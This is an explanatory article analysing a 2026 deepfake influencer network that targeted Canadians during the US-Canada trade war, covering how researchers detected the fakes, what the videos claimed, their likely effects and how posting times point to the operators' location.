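# Who ran the deepfake influencer network aimed at Canadians during the trade war, and why

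## What is the network, and when did it appear?

Between 7 August and 4 November 2026, at least 293 TikTok and Instagram accounts posted short videos about Canada and its trade war with the United States. Many of the videos showed real influencers saying things they had never said. Whoever ran the accounts had copied the influencers' footage, added an AI-generated voice and redrawn the lips to match. *Stolen Faces* (Steel et al., 2026), from the Media Ecosystem Observatory (MEO), a research group based at McGill University, reports 257 accounts on TikTok and 36 on Instagram. Their 3,201 videos drew 22.1 million plays, 82% of them on TikTok.

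The operators used the face of Ashley Hetherington, an American content creator, among others. On 17 June 2026 Hetherington posted a four-minute TikTok about dating as a Christian woman. On 25 October an Instagram account called Raven posted what looked like the same video, except that Hetherington now seemed to be talking about Canadian job losses, US tariffs and a referendum in Alberta. For *AI deepfakes use Canadian influencers’ faces to spread political disinformation*, Serapio (2026) interviewed Cole Bennett, a Canadian political commentator who learned of similar fakes that month when followers began sending him the clips.

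The network began with three active accounts that together posted two videos a day. By the end of the 90-day period, 157 accounts were posting 108 a day. Active accounts averaged about two videos every three days at both points, so the operators increased output by using more accounts. Most of that growth probably came late, because a steady climb from 2 to 108 videos a day would have averaged 55, and the actual average was about 36.

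The 22.1 million plays can include repeat plays by the same person, and 5.1 million of them came from a single fabricated story about a 48-hour ultimatum from President Donald Trump. Steel and colleagues found 16,055 TikTok followers registered in Canada and 14,467 registered in the United States. Those two groups made up most of the total, so the accounts had fewer than about 61,000 TikTok followers altogether, or under 240 each on average. Their videos still drew some 18 million plays on TikTok, which suggests that they reached people through TikTok's recommendation feed more than through followers. The researchers think their totals are too low, because the network was still expanding when they stopped collecting data. Every account was still active on 11 November, the day before they published. TikTok announced on 13 November that it had removed accounts associated with the network, according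 to CTV News' *TikTok says it has taken down deepfake videos spreading trade falsehoods* (2026).

### The researchers and their report

The Media Ecosystem Observatory (MEO) is a joint project of McGill and the University of Toronto, and its researchers have studied how information circulates in Canada since 2019. It publishes through McGill's Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, so some news coverage credits the centre with the finding. MEO works with other researchers and civil society organisations through the Canadian Digital Media Research Network, which is funded by the federal department Canadian Heritage through its Digital Citizen Initiative. Federal money therefore supports a research programme that investigates videos attacking the federal government, among others. That is a good reason to make the evidence public, and MEO says it publishes its data and methods.

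MEO does much of its work without asking the platforms for permission. Its researchers collect the videos, captions, posting times and account details that TikTok or Instagram shows to any visitor. They do not have the companies' records of login addresses, phone numbers, devices or payments, which matter a good deal in working out who ran the network.

*Stolen Faces* is an incident report, a public assessment of one episode that researchers issue quickly, often while the episode is still going on. It sets out what they could and could not establish by publication. An earlier incident report, Ross, Steel and colleagues' *Slopaganda* (2026), described 20 YouTube channels with nearly 40 million views that promoted Alberta's secession and its annexation by the United States. The researchers could not confirm the channels' origin or intent, and the channels came down after press coverage. In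 June 2026 members of the group published another investigation, Lavigne, Desblancs-Patel and colleagues' *Facebook's News Slop Economy* (2026), about a foreign-run network of 340 Facebook pages that earned money from AI-generated fake news. The deepfake network was the third large foreign or apparently foreign network that MEO had documented in about seven months. Steel and colleagues thought it stood out from the others partly because they could see no way for it to make money.

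### The trade war and four votes

The first videos appeared 18 months into the trade war. Trump announced tariffs on Canadian goods on 1 February 2025, and Justin Trudeau, then prime minister, announced counter-tariffs, as the NATO Association of Canada recounts in *The Instrumentalization of Disinformation in the US-Canada Trade War*. Both countries had a lot at stake, since their trade in goods and services came to $872.3 billion in 2025, according to US government figures cited by Percival (2026) in *Canada eyes trade deal with Trump within two weeks*.

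Relations worsened in the summer of 2026, when the United States declined on 1 July to extend its free trade agreement with Canada and Mexico (CUSMA in Canada, USMCA in the United States). That decision started annual reviews, according to *U.S. declines CUSMA renewal, cites deal’s ‘shortcomings’* (Van Dyk, 2026). The agreement stays in force until 2036.

By mid-August negotiators were trying to head off new 50% tariffs on $20 billion of Canadian goods. The public mood in Canada was sour. Trump had repeatedly spoken of making the country the 51st state, and nearly 218,000 people had signed a petition to expel the US ambassador (CBS News, *U.S., Canada in last-minute talks*). Trump then gave the negotiators more time (CTV News, *Trump extends tariff deadline as Canada, U.S. attempt to hammer out deal*, 2026). But Prime Minister Mark Carney suspended the talks minutes before the new deadline,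 and the tariffs took effect early on 22 August (CTV News, *PM Carney speaks after trade talks with U.S. break down*, 2026). Real deadlines were being set, moved and missed, so a made-up 48-hour ultimatum would not have looked out of place.

The Trump administration based the new tariffs on Section 338 of the Tariff Act of 1930, which lets a president impose extra duties on countries that discriminate against American commerce. The tariffs covered goods including furniture, electronics, industrial machinery, textiles and sporting equipment. Canada retaliated nearly dollar for dollar, with tariffs on C$27.6 billion (about US$20 billion) of American goods. Percival dates the retaliation to September, but an Associated Press story published by ABC News, *The US and Canada could pull back from an all-out trade war* (2026), was already describing tit-for-tat tariffs on 26 August. On 29 September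 the US government banned imports of some Canadian products, including alcoholic drinks, motorcycles and certain dairy goods. Trump had also threatened to double the tariff on Canadian cars to 50% from 1 January 2027.

Talks resumed in the autumn. Sources told Global News that they doubted a deal would come before the US midterm elections (*Canada-U.S. trade talks ‘moving quickly’ at political level ahead of midterms*). None did, and in early December Canadian officials hoped for a preliminary agreement at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December.

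Four votes fell inside the same three months:

- **Quebec, 5 October.** The Parti Québécois, which wants Quebec to become independent, won a minority government with about 28% of the vote. Its leader had promised a referendum on sovereignty, as The Canadian Press noted in *Five takeways from Quebec election as Parti Québécois forms minority government* (2026). The party took 59 seats, by the count in 98.5's *Un gouvernement minoritaire pour le Parti québécois* (2026), five short of a majority.
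- **Alberta, 19 October.** Albertans voted on whether to stay in Canada or begin a process that could lead to a later, binding vote on separation. It was not a direct vote on independence, as ABC News' *Alberta voters reject a move toward independence in referendum backing Canadian unity* (2026) explains. With 89% of ballots counted, about 75% of voters had chosen to remain, according to CTV News' *Albertans divided on immigration questions after rejecting separation. Live updates* (2026). Turnout on the question reached 70.4%, in the official figures that Chong (2026) gives in *Referendum Official Results* for the province's election agency.
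- **British Columbia, 24 October.** Premier David Eby of the New Democratic Party had called a snap election two years early. The province's Conservatives won a majority and Eby said he would resign as party leader, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. election latest* (2026).
- **United States, 3 November.** Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress in the midterm elections.

This calendar is only weak evidence of motive. The first videos appeared two weeks before the trade talks collapsed and two months before Quebec voted. On 4 November, after all four votes were over, the accounts were still posting about 100 videos a day. Operators trying to swing a single election or referendum would have had little reason to keep up that pace, so the timing better fits an interest in the trade war or in Canadian politics generally. But tariffs and elections also draw large audiences to political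 videos, so someone seeking views for money could have picked the same months.

### What attribution involves

A deepfake, such as Raven's video of Hetherington, is video or audio altered or generated with AI so that a real person seems to say or do something they didn't. An AI avatar is an on-screen presenter generated by AI without footage of a real person. Some of the YouTube channels in *Slopaganda* used avatars, and others used paid American voice actors.

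An inauthentic network is a set of accounts that hide who runs them and act together while posing as separate people. An influence operation is an organised and usually covert effort to shape what a public believes or does, for a political end. The two often go together, but an inauthentic network can also have a purpose that isn't political. The 340 Facebook pages formed an inauthentic network, yet Lavigne and colleagues describe it as a content farm, a business that mass-produces cheap posts or videos to earn money from the attention they draw. Researchers can often tell from the accounts alone that they are fake and coordinated, but to call the network an influence operation they need evidence of what the operators wanted. False political claims are not enough, because such claims can also make money.

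Attribution means establishing who is behind a network, and it has three steps that need different evidence. The first is to find where the people running the accounts work, which posting hours, language settings and registration details can all indicate. The second is to identify the operator, the person, company or agency that controls the accounts. This generally requires something that ties the accounts to an identity, such as a phone number, a payment or a reused username. The third is to identify the sponsor, whoever orders or pays for the network. The sponsor may differ from the operator and live in another country, and the evidence is usually a contract, a money trail or testimony from an insider.

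The people who supply a network's accounts may not be the people who run it. Spamouflage, a long-running covert influence operation linked to China, posts through large numbers of fake accounts on many platforms. Fulde-Hardy, in *#PuppetMaster*, a study for the network analysis company Graphika, traced Facebook accounts used in some of that activity to a business that sold accounts, mostly under the name Salva Store, and advertised on YouTube and Telegram. Graphika concluded with high confidence that the seller was in Bangladesh, but the seller was a supplier, and other people used the accounts to spread Spamouflage's messages.

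The same reasoning applies to the accounts that MEO found. If TikTok or Instagram lists an account as registered in China, that is evidence about location, but fairly weak evidence if the account has changed hands. It does not show whether a marketing firm, a lone freelancer or a state agency controls the account, let alone who pays for the work.

Steel and colleagues conclude that the network is inauthentic and targets Canadians, and that its operators are almost certainly outside North America, because the posting and registration times do not fit the continent's time zones. They do not know who the operators are or what the network is for. Their only clue to the country is that some accounts have Chinese-language settings or were registered in China.

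## How do researchers know the accounts were fake and run together?

Raven's video of Ashley Hetherington is the easiest fake to check because her original is available for comparison. Whoever ran the account took the first 21 seconds of her four-minute TikTok about dating and put a new voice over them. The Instagram reel lasts 200 seconds, so the operators stretched the footage by playing it alternately forward and backward, for about nine and a half passes in total. Reversing the clip probably helped hide the joins, since each pass starts on the frame where the last one ended and Hetherington's head never jumps. The extra length may also have mattered for platform payments.

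Steel and colleagues played the two videos in step and measured how closely different parts of the picture matched. For each part, they calculated the correlation between the pixel values in the original and those of the same pixels in the copy. A score of 1 means the two versions of that part are identical, and a score near 0 means they are no more alike than two unrelated pictures. The median scores were 0.90 for the hair, 0.84 for the eyes and 0.61 for the mouth.

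All three scores fit real footage with a redrawn mouth, and together they rule out the simpler explanations. If Raven had only laid a new voice over the old footage, the mouth would have matched about as well as the hair. If an AI tool had generated the whole video from a photograph of Hetherington, her hair and eyes would not have followed the original movement for movement. She also could not have filmed a second video herself, because nobody repeats 21 seconds of small head movements exactly.

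The hair and eyes score slightly below 1, as expected after a platform compresses and resizes a video. Compression affects the whole picture, so it can't explain the mouth's much lower score. A slight timing error between the two videos is a more plausible explanation, because lips move more than hair and would be affected most. But the eyes also move and blink, and they still scored 0.84.

The six reels of Andrei Jikh, another content creator, avoid the timing problem. An Instagram account called @anasxpongofurrov43 posted them between 23 and 30 October. All were made from one clip of Jikh but had different scripts, some of which contradict each other. One reel was about Canada's economy and another about a correction in real estate. In all six, Jikh's head, eyes and shoulders move the same way, and only his mouth moves differently. No one could give six different talks with the same shoulder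 movements, so a viewer could spot the fakery by watching the reels side by side, without measuring anything.

Cole Bennett, the Canadian commentator, knew he had never spoken the words in the clips his followers sent him. "They were using an AI voice over my video," he told Serapio. Bennett, 29, has gained hundreds of thousands of followers in two years by talking about politics in Alberta, Canada and the United States. The latest fakes appeared in October, while he was posting about the Alberta referendum. A stranger would have had less reason to doubt a political video of Bennett than one of Hetherington, who had been talking about dating. Bennett didn't say which accounts had posted the copies, so they may not have come from the 293 that MEO found. But his story does show that somebody was faking videos of a Canadian political commentator in the same month.

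### Voices, scripts and labels

Guglielminetti's summary of *Stolen Faces* gives figures for the whole network, which matter because a few well-documented fakes don't prove that the other 3,000 or so videos were fake. The operators copied 226 people, and detectors classed 94% of the voices as synthetic and about 46% of the scripts as fully machine-written. Since there were 293 accounts, either some shared a face or some used no real person at all.

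How far to trust the percentages depends on how often the detectors make mistakes. Two error rates matter: the share of AI-made items that a detector catches, and the share of human-made items that it flags by mistake. If both are known, the true share of AI-made items is:

(share flagged − false alarm rate) ÷ (catch rate − false alarm rate)

Some made-up error rates show how much difference this makes. If a voice detector catches 98% of synthetic voices and wrongly flags 5% of real ones, a result of 94% means that about 96% of the voices were synthetic. If it wrongly flags 20% of real voices, the answer is still about 95%. The script figure is much less certain. If a detector catches 90% of machine-written scripts and wrongly flags 20% of human-written ones, a result of 46% means that about 37% of the scripts were machine-written. If it catches 60% and wrongly flags 5%, the same result means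 that about 75% were. So it is fairly safe to conclude that nearly all the voices were artificial, but "about half" is only a rough estimate for the scripts. The script figure also leaves out any text that a chatbot drafted and a person edited.

Neither figure would prove deception on its own, because many honest creators use text-to-speech voices or have chatbots draft their scripts. The artificial voices count as evidence here because the operators matched them to the lips of real people who had never said the words, and because none of the network's videos disclosed any use of AI.

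TikTok can label videos it identifies as AI-generated. Steel and colleagues found the label on only 4% of the videos built on real creators' footage. For videos with AI avatars, the figure was 92%, according to Guglielminetti's summary. One likely reason is that every part of an avatar is artificial, while a video like Raven's is mostly genuine camera footage. Avatar software may also attach a hidden marker that TikTok can read.

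That left it largely to the people copied, or their followers, to notice. In November 2026 TikTok launched a tool that lets politicians and accounts with large followings find and report AI-generated videos that use their image without consent (CNA, *TikTok launches tool to help public figures detect deepfakes globally*, 2026). The tool might have helped Bennett if the copies were on TikTok, but it would not have found the fakes of Hetherington and Jikh, which were on Instagram.

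### Why take an influencer's face?

Influencers now produce a large part of what Canadians see about politics online. In its data on the 2025 federal election, the Media Ecosystem Observatory's *Power shift* (2025) attributes 47% of political posts to influencers, 28% to news outlets and 18% to politicians. The study also followed 1,097 political influencers across six platforms from January 2024 to July 2025 and compared them with news outlets and politicians:

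| | Posts | Likes | Likes per post (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political influencers | 4.1 million | 815.7 million | 200 |
| News outlets | 2.8 million | 312.6 million | 110 |
| Politicians | 1.1 million | 184.0 million | 170 |

Influencers accounted for about 51% of the posts and 62% of the likes. In a late-summer 2025 survey of 1,431 Canadians by the Media Ecosystem Observatory, 42% said they engaged at least sometimes with political content from influencers, which could mean just watching it. Among people aged 18 to 34, the figure was 64%. About a third of respondents had come across influencers through a platform's recommendations, and only 20% through a direct search. Many Canadians are therefore used to hearing about politics from people they didn't look for, and most viewers probably came across the network's videos the same way.

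These figures explain why an operator would want accounts that look like influencers', but not quite why they would choose Hetherington, who is American and whose original video had nothing to do with politics. Raven didn't use her name either, so the account gained little from her reputation. It did gain 21 seconds of a real person talking naturally to a camera. A face that few Canadians connect with politics may even be safer to use, because Bennett's followers recognised him and warned him. Real footage also got past TikTok's label far more often than avatars did, although the operators may not have known that when they chose it.

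### What ties the accounts together

Steel and colleagues found the 293 accounts by following video formats, titles, captions and typos that recurred across TikTok and Instagram. Some of these clues are much better than others. Thousands of unrelated accounts show a person talking to the camera about the news, so a shared format is weak evidence by itself. Similar titles are better evidence, but two people covering the same tariff announcement can end up with the same headline, especially if they ask the same chatbot for one.

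Shared typos are stronger evidence of coordination. People can misspell a sentence in many ways, and chatbots rarely misspell anything, so when the same mistake appears in several accounts' captions, the text probably came from one source. A stranger could have copied a popular video along with its caption, but that is less likely where the same faulty caption appears with a different face and voice, because the person posting it must have made a new video to go with the old text. The matches also appeared across TikTok and Instagram, so a template built into either platform can't account for all of them.

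The researchers had used a similar method on the YouTube channels that promoted Alberta's secession. Chris Ross, who led that study, and his colleagues started with a known channel, Canadian Reporter, and searched YouTube for the titles of all its videos. The search brought up more than 1,000 channels, and they included about 20 in the network, so most channels found by a title search may be unrelated to the original. In CTV News' *Co-ordinated network of fake YouTube channels pushing Alberta secession and U.S. annexation*, Ross listed the signs of coordination as repeated scripts, shared clips, and near-identical titles that several channels posted at the same time.

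Evidence of this kind can show that the videos came from the same templates, texts or tools. It is much weaker evidence of a single operator, because several customers can buy from one supplier. In *Désinformation et IA*, Malherbe (2026) describes an investigation by the technology news site 404 Media into a start-up that sells accounts, content and fake engagement in one subscription. A hack revealed that the company had a farm of 1,100 phones and hundreds of artificial influencers on TikTok, who promoted products without disclosing that the videos were ads. If two unconnected customers bought political videos from such a business, their accounts could easily share a format, captions and typos.

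Other kinds of suppliers could leave similar traces. *Paid actors, AI writing* (Tani, 2026) describes "ghost creators" who reached millions of Americans with nearly identical videos attacking Democrats. Canadian Reporter and two other misleading channels on Canadian politics used hosts who advertise themselves as presenters or voiceover artists, according to a Canadian Press investigation carried by Global News. Anyone can hire these hosts, so two channels with the same host may have different owners.

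The Alberta case also shows that matching titles reveal little about who is responsible. The researchers identified the network without knowing where it came from. Some of the early clues were again mistakes, such as narrators mispronouncing "Regina" or saying "Atlanta" instead of "Alberta". *The real cost of foreign slopaganda on Canadian democracy* (Ceolin, Ross and Tenove, 2026) later reported that Dutch content creators were behind the videos, but this does not settle whether they worked as one team or separately followed the same recipe.

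A single operator or team still looks more likely to have run the deepfake network than a crowd of unconnected customers using the same video tool. The accounts kept to Canada and its trade war, whereas customers of a general video tool would probably make videos on many subjects. The posting rate per account also stayed steady as the network grew, which would make sense if one team was putting each new account on the same posting schedule.

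Neither argument is conclusive. The researchers searched for matching titles and captions, so they would not have found accounts that used the same software to talk about, say, skincare, and the narrow subject is partly a result of that method. The steady posting rate could come from a subscription that allows each customer a set number of videos. The researchers would also have missed accounts whose operators wrote new captions, and they could have included a few copycats.

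TikTok's login and device records would be a better test, since they can show whether the same people or machines controlled accounts that look separate. According to CTV News, TikTok described the accounts as associated with a network when it announced the removals. That supports the view that the accounts belonged together, but it doesn't establish whether one operator controlled them all.

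## What did the videos say, and did they divide viewers?

About 84% of the network's 3,201 videos were about Canada. Videos about the trade war, a category in which Steel and colleagues included tariffs, trade talks, boycotts and the economic fallout, accounted for 71% of all plays. The accounts also posted about the votes in Alberta, Quebec, British Columbia and the United States, according to Serapio, and at least once about the property market.

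The subjects of the videos are good evidence that the operators were aiming at Canadians, because the operators chose them. On TikTok, the accounts had 16,055 Canadian followers, between 26% and 53% of the total, and 14,467 American ones. Canada has about an eighth of the population of the United States, so relative to population the accounts had roughly nine times as many followers there. But videos about Canadian tariffs would attract more Canadians than Americans whatever the operators intended, so the follower numbers add little to this evidence.

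Some of the American followers may have come for videos about the midterms, but there is also an American audience for bad news about Canada. DisinfoWatch's *U.S. Influencer Amplifies False Narratives About Canada to 1.5 Million YouTube Viewers* (2026) describes three videos that Cash Jordan, a pro-Trump American influencer, published within about a week in October. One presented the trade war as breaking Canada apart and Alberta's referendum as an imminent step toward independence. It had 476,000 views, about as many as 69 average videos from the deepfake network combined. An operator could therefore attract American viewers with videos about Canada.

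Followers are also an unreliable measure of who watched, since most plays probably came through the recommendation feed, and TikTok does not publish where a video's viewers live. It is reasonable to conclude that the network targeted Canadians, but nobody outside the platforms can tell how many of the 22.1 million plays came from viewers in Canada.

### The 48-hour ultimatum

The network's most-played story was an invented one about a 48-hour ultimatum from Trump, in a confrontation that also involved Carney and military contracts. The operators used it in 161 videos on 129 accounts. Those videos made up 5% of the network's total but drew about 23% of its plays.

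| | Videos | Plays | Plays per video (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ultimatum story | 161 | 5.1 million | 31,700 |
| Everything else | 3,040 | 17.0 million | 5,600 |
| Whole network | 3,201 | 22.1 million | 6,900 |

On average, a video about the ultimatum drew nearly six times as many plays as a video about anything else, though a few hits could account for most of that difference. The ultimatum videos also make the trade war look more popular. Without them, its share of plays is about 62%, assuming Steel and colleagues counted the ultimatum as part of the trade war, which seems likely.

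The story appeared in 161 videos on 129 accounts, so at least 97 accounts must have posted it exactly once. People running their own accounts would be tempted to repeat a story that had just done well for them, and most of these accounts didn't. This looks more like one team giving the same story to many accounts, although a supplier sending it to many customers would produce the same pattern.

The real dispute was strange enough to make the story believable. Canada imposed its retaliatory tariffs on 8 September, just after the Labor Day weekend. The New Republic's *Canada Retaliates With Tariffs as Trump Resorts to Posting AI Slop* describes how Trump spent that weekend posting AI-generated images, including one in which he stood over Carney on a hockey rink and said, "Get up, Governor." Viewers who had seen that on the news had little reason to find an ultimatum far-fetched. A 48-hour deadline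 is also much easier to explain in a short video than a schedule of tariffs on furniture and machinery.

Steel and colleagues found clear falsehoods in the most-watched videos that they checked. That finding can't be extended to all 3,201 videos, because invented stories may have drawn more viewers by being more dramatic than the news. Many of the less popular videos could have been fairly accurate accounts of real events, read out by a deepfake with a stolen face.

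### Messages that contradict each other

The videos took different sides. Some attacked Trump, others attacked Carney's government, and some supported Alberta separatism. Some portrayed Canada as collapsing, others as thriving.

Some of these messages are compatible. A person can dislike both Trump and Carney, and a supporter of Alberta's independence may well believe that Canada is falling apart. Others contradict each other, sometimes on the same account. On 23 October, the Instagram account that had copied Andrei Jikh posted a reel in which he seemed to say that Canada's economy was "collapsing even faster than previously thought". In another of the account's reels, he seemed to say that Canada was building a future beyond the United States.

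Whoever ran such an account was probably not working toward one particular outcome, such as Alberta's separation or Canadian concessions on trade. Someone who wanted Albertans to leave Canada would not pay for videos about how well Canada was doing.

The YouTube channels that promoted Alberta's secession were far more consistent. Ross and colleagues found that those channels built their case on grievances Albertans really held. Yet the researchers could not confirm a political motive there either, so a consistent message is not proof of one. Some state campaigns have deliberately supported both sides of a dispute, so a political purpose is also possible when the message is inconsistent.

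### Division, clicks or automation?

The mixture has three plausible explanations. The operators may have wanted to divide Canadians, chosen whatever scripts got views, or set up software to rewrite the news and paid little attention to the results. Automation is a method, so it could be combined with either of the first two motives.

If division was the goal, the choice of subjects makes sense. The trade war sets Canadians against Americans, the Alberta referendum set Albertans against each other and against Ottawa, and attacks on Carney appeal to people who already dislike the government. An operator trying to divide people would want messages for every side.

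But it would make sense to use separate accounts for separatists and for people boycotting American goods, so that each audience came to trust its own accounts. The Jikh account mixed the two. The mistake may not have mattered much, because people who see a video in a recommendation feed rarely look through the account's other posts. The reel about a real estate correction is harder to explain, since it is not obvious which Canadians it would turn against each other.

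The search for clicks explains the real estate reel, because worries about house prices attract viewers too. It also explains the political contradictions, which appeared in other networks that depended on attention. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy (2026) found that the operators of the 340 Facebook pages used one template for different public figures, including politicians from opposing parties, and only had to change the name. According to Global News, two of the YouTube channels with hired hosts, Canadian Reporter and Effect Reporter, leaned both left and right while exaggerating the effects of the trade war.

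Videos made for clicks don't need to persuade anyone. Indicator's *101 TikTok accounts masquerading as real news spread misinformation to millions* describes hoax accounts that used news organisations' logos. They only needed someone to stop scrolling for the three seconds that might earn money. Trump, Carney and a ticking clock could hold a viewer's attention in the same way as a familiar logo. This explanation is weakened because Steel and colleagues could see no way for the deepfake network to make money from its views, although views can be useful for other reasons, such as building up accounts for later use.

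Automatically rewriting news articles would produce contradictory scripts without anyone intending it. News reports cover job losses one day and new export markets the next, so software that turned each article into a lively script would produce some videos in which Canada is collapsing and others in which it is recovering. Roughly half the scripts appear to be machine-written, which is consistent with this explanation, though that estimate is uncertain.

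Similar accounts have posted about Canada before. The Canadian Digital Media Research Network (2024) investigated a set of newly created bots that became known for posts about a political rally in Kirkland Lake, Ontario. It attributed them to a single actor, probably using a cheap or badly prompted language model. The bots posted constantly about recent news, and Canada was only an incidental topic.

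That last detail is an important difference, because 84% of the deepfake network's videos were about Canada. The network can't have been rewriting the world's news at random, so somebody must have chosen the country, even if software did everything else.

The ultimatum also counts against the idea that nobody was paying attention. A language model might produce a false ultimatum once while rewriting an article about tariffs, but it would not independently generate the same one 161 times. Either someone reused the script, or the software kept drawing on the same false story. That story might have come from another website, or from the network's own successful videos if the operators had told the software to imitate whatever got the most plays.

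Judging by the content alone, the videos were most likely produced largely by automation, with a focus on Canada and on stories that attract views. This would explain the contradictions, the real estate reel and the heavy use of one dramatic fabrication. The operators may instead have wanted to divide Canadians, a possibility that remains mainly because that aim would have led to many of the same videos.

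Two further checks could separate these explanations. If individual accounts stuck to one camp, that would point towards division. The second check is when the ultimatum videos appeared. If a few did well and dozens of copies followed over the next weeks, the operators were probably chasing views. If all 161 appeared within a day or two, the operators had committed to the story before they knew how it would perform.

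### From "divisive" to "polarise"

In their key findings, Steel and colleagues call the videos' content "politically divisive" but say they do not know what the network is for. They add that the operators were willing to spread falsehoods that set Canadians against the United States, their own government and each other. That willingness does not show that the network was built to polarise Canadians, because someone who wanted only views could be just as willing.

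Press coverage used similar words. Serapio also wrote of "politically divisive content" and said the motive was unknown, while CTV News called the content "divisive and false" when it reported TikTok's removals. "Polarise" is stronger than "divisive" because it suggests a purpose or a result. The report's subtitle, which describes the network as "inflaming" the trade war, could be misread in the same way.

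Serapio also interviewed Mohit Rajhans, a media and technology expert, who said that people can make such videos out of pure boredom and "don't even have to have a real agenda". Rajhans was talking about how easy the technology is to use and had no special evidence about this network. Boredom is an unlikely reason to run 293 accounts for three months, but people can make divisive videos without any interest in dividing viewers.

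There is strong evidence that the videos' content was divisive. Anyone can watch one that blames Ottawa for ruining Alberta and see that it would annoy people. But this doesn't show that the operators intended to divide people, because the videos are compatible with several motives. It also doesn't show that Canadians became more divided, which would require evidence from Canadians themselves.

### Did viewers believe the videos?

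The comments are the closest thing to direct evidence of what viewers thought. Steel and colleagues found that only 6.3% of the comments they analysed raised the possibility of fakery, bots or propaganda. Most people who commented evidently wanted to talk about tariffs or politicians, which suggests the fakes were good enough to pass as real in a feed.

Just over 6% of comments voiced suspicion that the videos were fake, but this doesn't show how many viewers were fooled. Most viewers never comment, and those who suspect a fake may scroll on. If a quarter of viewers were suspicious but only a fifth as likely to comment as everyone else, about 6% of comments would mention the suspicion, assuming all of theirs did. If suspicious viewers were instead twice as likely to comment, because they wanted to warn others, the same figure would mean that only about 3% of viewers were suspicious. Operators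 can also delete awkward comments, and some commenters may themselves have been fake.

Viewers can also believe a video is real without accepting its claims. A man in Calgary might take the speaker for a real influencer and still think the story of the ultimatum was nonsense.

Play counts are even less informative about belief. A play may last only a second or two. More importantly, TikTok tends to recommend political videos to people who already watch them, so an angry comment under a video about Carney may come from someone who was just as angry before seeing it. To detect a change of opinion, researchers need to know what viewers thought beforehand and compare them with similar people who didn't see the videos.

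In a 2023 study of an earlier foreign influence campaign, published in *Nature Communications*, Gregory Eady, Tom Paskhalis, Jan Zilinsky and colleagues surveyed nearly 1,500 Americans repeatedly during the 2016 presidential race and linked their answers to their Twitter feeds. This let them estimate how often each person had been exposed to posts from the Internet Research Agency, a Russian company that ran accounts posing as Americans, and whether that person's views changed.

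The study found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes, polarisation or voting. Just 1% of users accounted for 70% of exposure, which was concentrated among people who already identified strongly as Republicans. Respondents also saw far more posts from American news organisations and politicians than from the Russian accounts.

This is a good reason to doubt that 22.1 million plays turned many Canadians against each other, but it isn't conclusive. The Russian campaign on Twitter mostly used written posts, while the deepfake network used video of real people apparently speaking to the viewer. TikTok also shows videos to people who follow none of the accounts, so exposure may have been less concentrated among committed partisans. And a survey of 1,500 people can miss a small effect, or a large effect on very few people.

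The other finding, that the Russian posts made up a small part of what people saw, probably does apply to Canada. Canadians could also hear about national collapse from real people. DisinfoWatch counted about 1.5 million viewers for Jordan's three videos, equal to 7% of the plays the whole deepfake network received in three months. If a Canadian watched both Jordan and the deepfakes and then read news about the tariffs, both the viewer and a researcher would have trouble telling which had caused a change of mind.

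The votes held that autumn are weak evidence of whether the videos divided viewers. Albertans chose to stay in Canada by about three to one, so the separatist videos did not come close to changing the outcome of the referendum. The result can't show whether they moved a few thousand votes, or whether the network's attacks on Trump moved as many the other way. Three days after Quebec's election, Agence Science-Presse's *L’IA et les élections* (2026) concluded that AI-generated content had not had the impact on the vote that people might have feared. But it was published five weeks before MEO made the network public, so it could not have considered MEO's findings.

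Play counts can also miss people who heard a false story elsewhere. DFRLab's *Deepfake video of Canadian Prime Minister reaches millions on TikTok, X* (2025) traced a fake announcement by Carney about new rules for cars, which first appeared on TikTok just before the 2025 federal election. The video carried a label saying it was AI-generated, fact-checkers debunked it, and it eventually came down, but TikTok influencers went on repeating its claims to their followers. People could have repeated the ultimatum in the same way, even after TikTok removed the accounts in November.

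## Where was the network run from?

Steel and colleagues estimated the operators' location from posting times, registration times, and the accounts' language and country settings. The subjects of the videos show who the operators were targeting, but they are weak evidence of where the operators were, because anyone with a chatbot can write about Canadian tariffs from any country.

### Working out a time zone from posting times

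Time-of-day analysis estimates where the people behind a set of posts are from the hours when they seem to be asleep. A researcher converts every posting time to one clock, usually UTC, the world's reference time, then counts the posts in each hour of the day and looks for a recurring quiet period. The researcher then works out where in the world that period would fall at night. On TikTok, each video's ID number contains its posting time. The ID of Ashley Hetherington's original video decodes to 19:29 UTC on 17 June, or 3:29 p.m. in Toronto.

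Here is an illustration with made-up numbers. Suppose a network posts 1,000 videos over ten days in mid-October, and only 30 of them appear between 17:00 and 22:00 UTC. If the operators posted evenly around the clock, those five hours would contain about 208 videos (1,000 × 5/24). Something is therefore stopping most of the work for five hours a day. In local time, the quiet period looks like this:

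| Place | Local time of the quiet period |
|---|---|
| Tokyo, Seoul | 2 to 7 a.m. |
| Beijing, Taipei, Manila, Kuala Lumpur, Singapore (UTC+8) | 1 to 6 a.m. |
| Hanoi, Bangkok | midnight to 5 a.m. |
| Dhaka | 11 p.m. to 4 a.m. |
| Amsterdam | 7 p.m. to midnight |
| Toronto | 1 to 6 p.m. the previous day |
| Vancouver | 10 a.m. to 3 p.m. the previous day |

If the operators lived in Canada, sleep would be a poor explanation for a lull in posting from 1 to 6 p.m. Toronto time. Heavy posting at 07:00 UTC would mean they were working at 3 p.m. if they were in Beijing, or at 3 a.m. if they were in Toronto.

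People often upload videos in batches, so the gap between 30 and 208 could be chance, though it would be too large for that if each upload were a separate event. Twenty timestamps from one sitting are only one piece of evidence about the uploader's habits. A quiet period that recurs on most days and across many accounts is therefore more convincing than a lopsided total.

Steel and colleagues analyzed 3,201 timestamps and found that the network's activity dropped off when it was night in East and Southeast Asia. Many of the timestamps were probably from the last few weeks.

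This method can identify a range of time zones but not a country. UTC+8 covers China, Taiwan, the Philippines, Malaysia and Singapore, as well as Perth in Australia and Irkutsk in Russia. Vietnam and Thailand are only an hour behind, and the method can't separate them from China because bedtimes within any office vary by more than an hour. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy found that the 340 Facebook pages that ran AI-generated fake news were largely operated from Vietnam, and those pages could have produced much the same daily pattern.

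Europe is easier to distinguish from China by posting times. If the Dutch creators behind the Alberta secession channels slept from 11 p.m. to 6 a.m., their quiet period would have run from 5 a.m. to noon Beijing time.

Holidays might help distinguish between countries that share a time zone. China's National Day holiday begins on 1 October and usually lasts about a week, while people in the Philippines and Malaysia work through most of it. A dip in the network's output that week would suggest it was run from China. The lack of a dip would be only weak evidence against China, because the network was expanding and software can post through a holiday.

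### Why registration times matter

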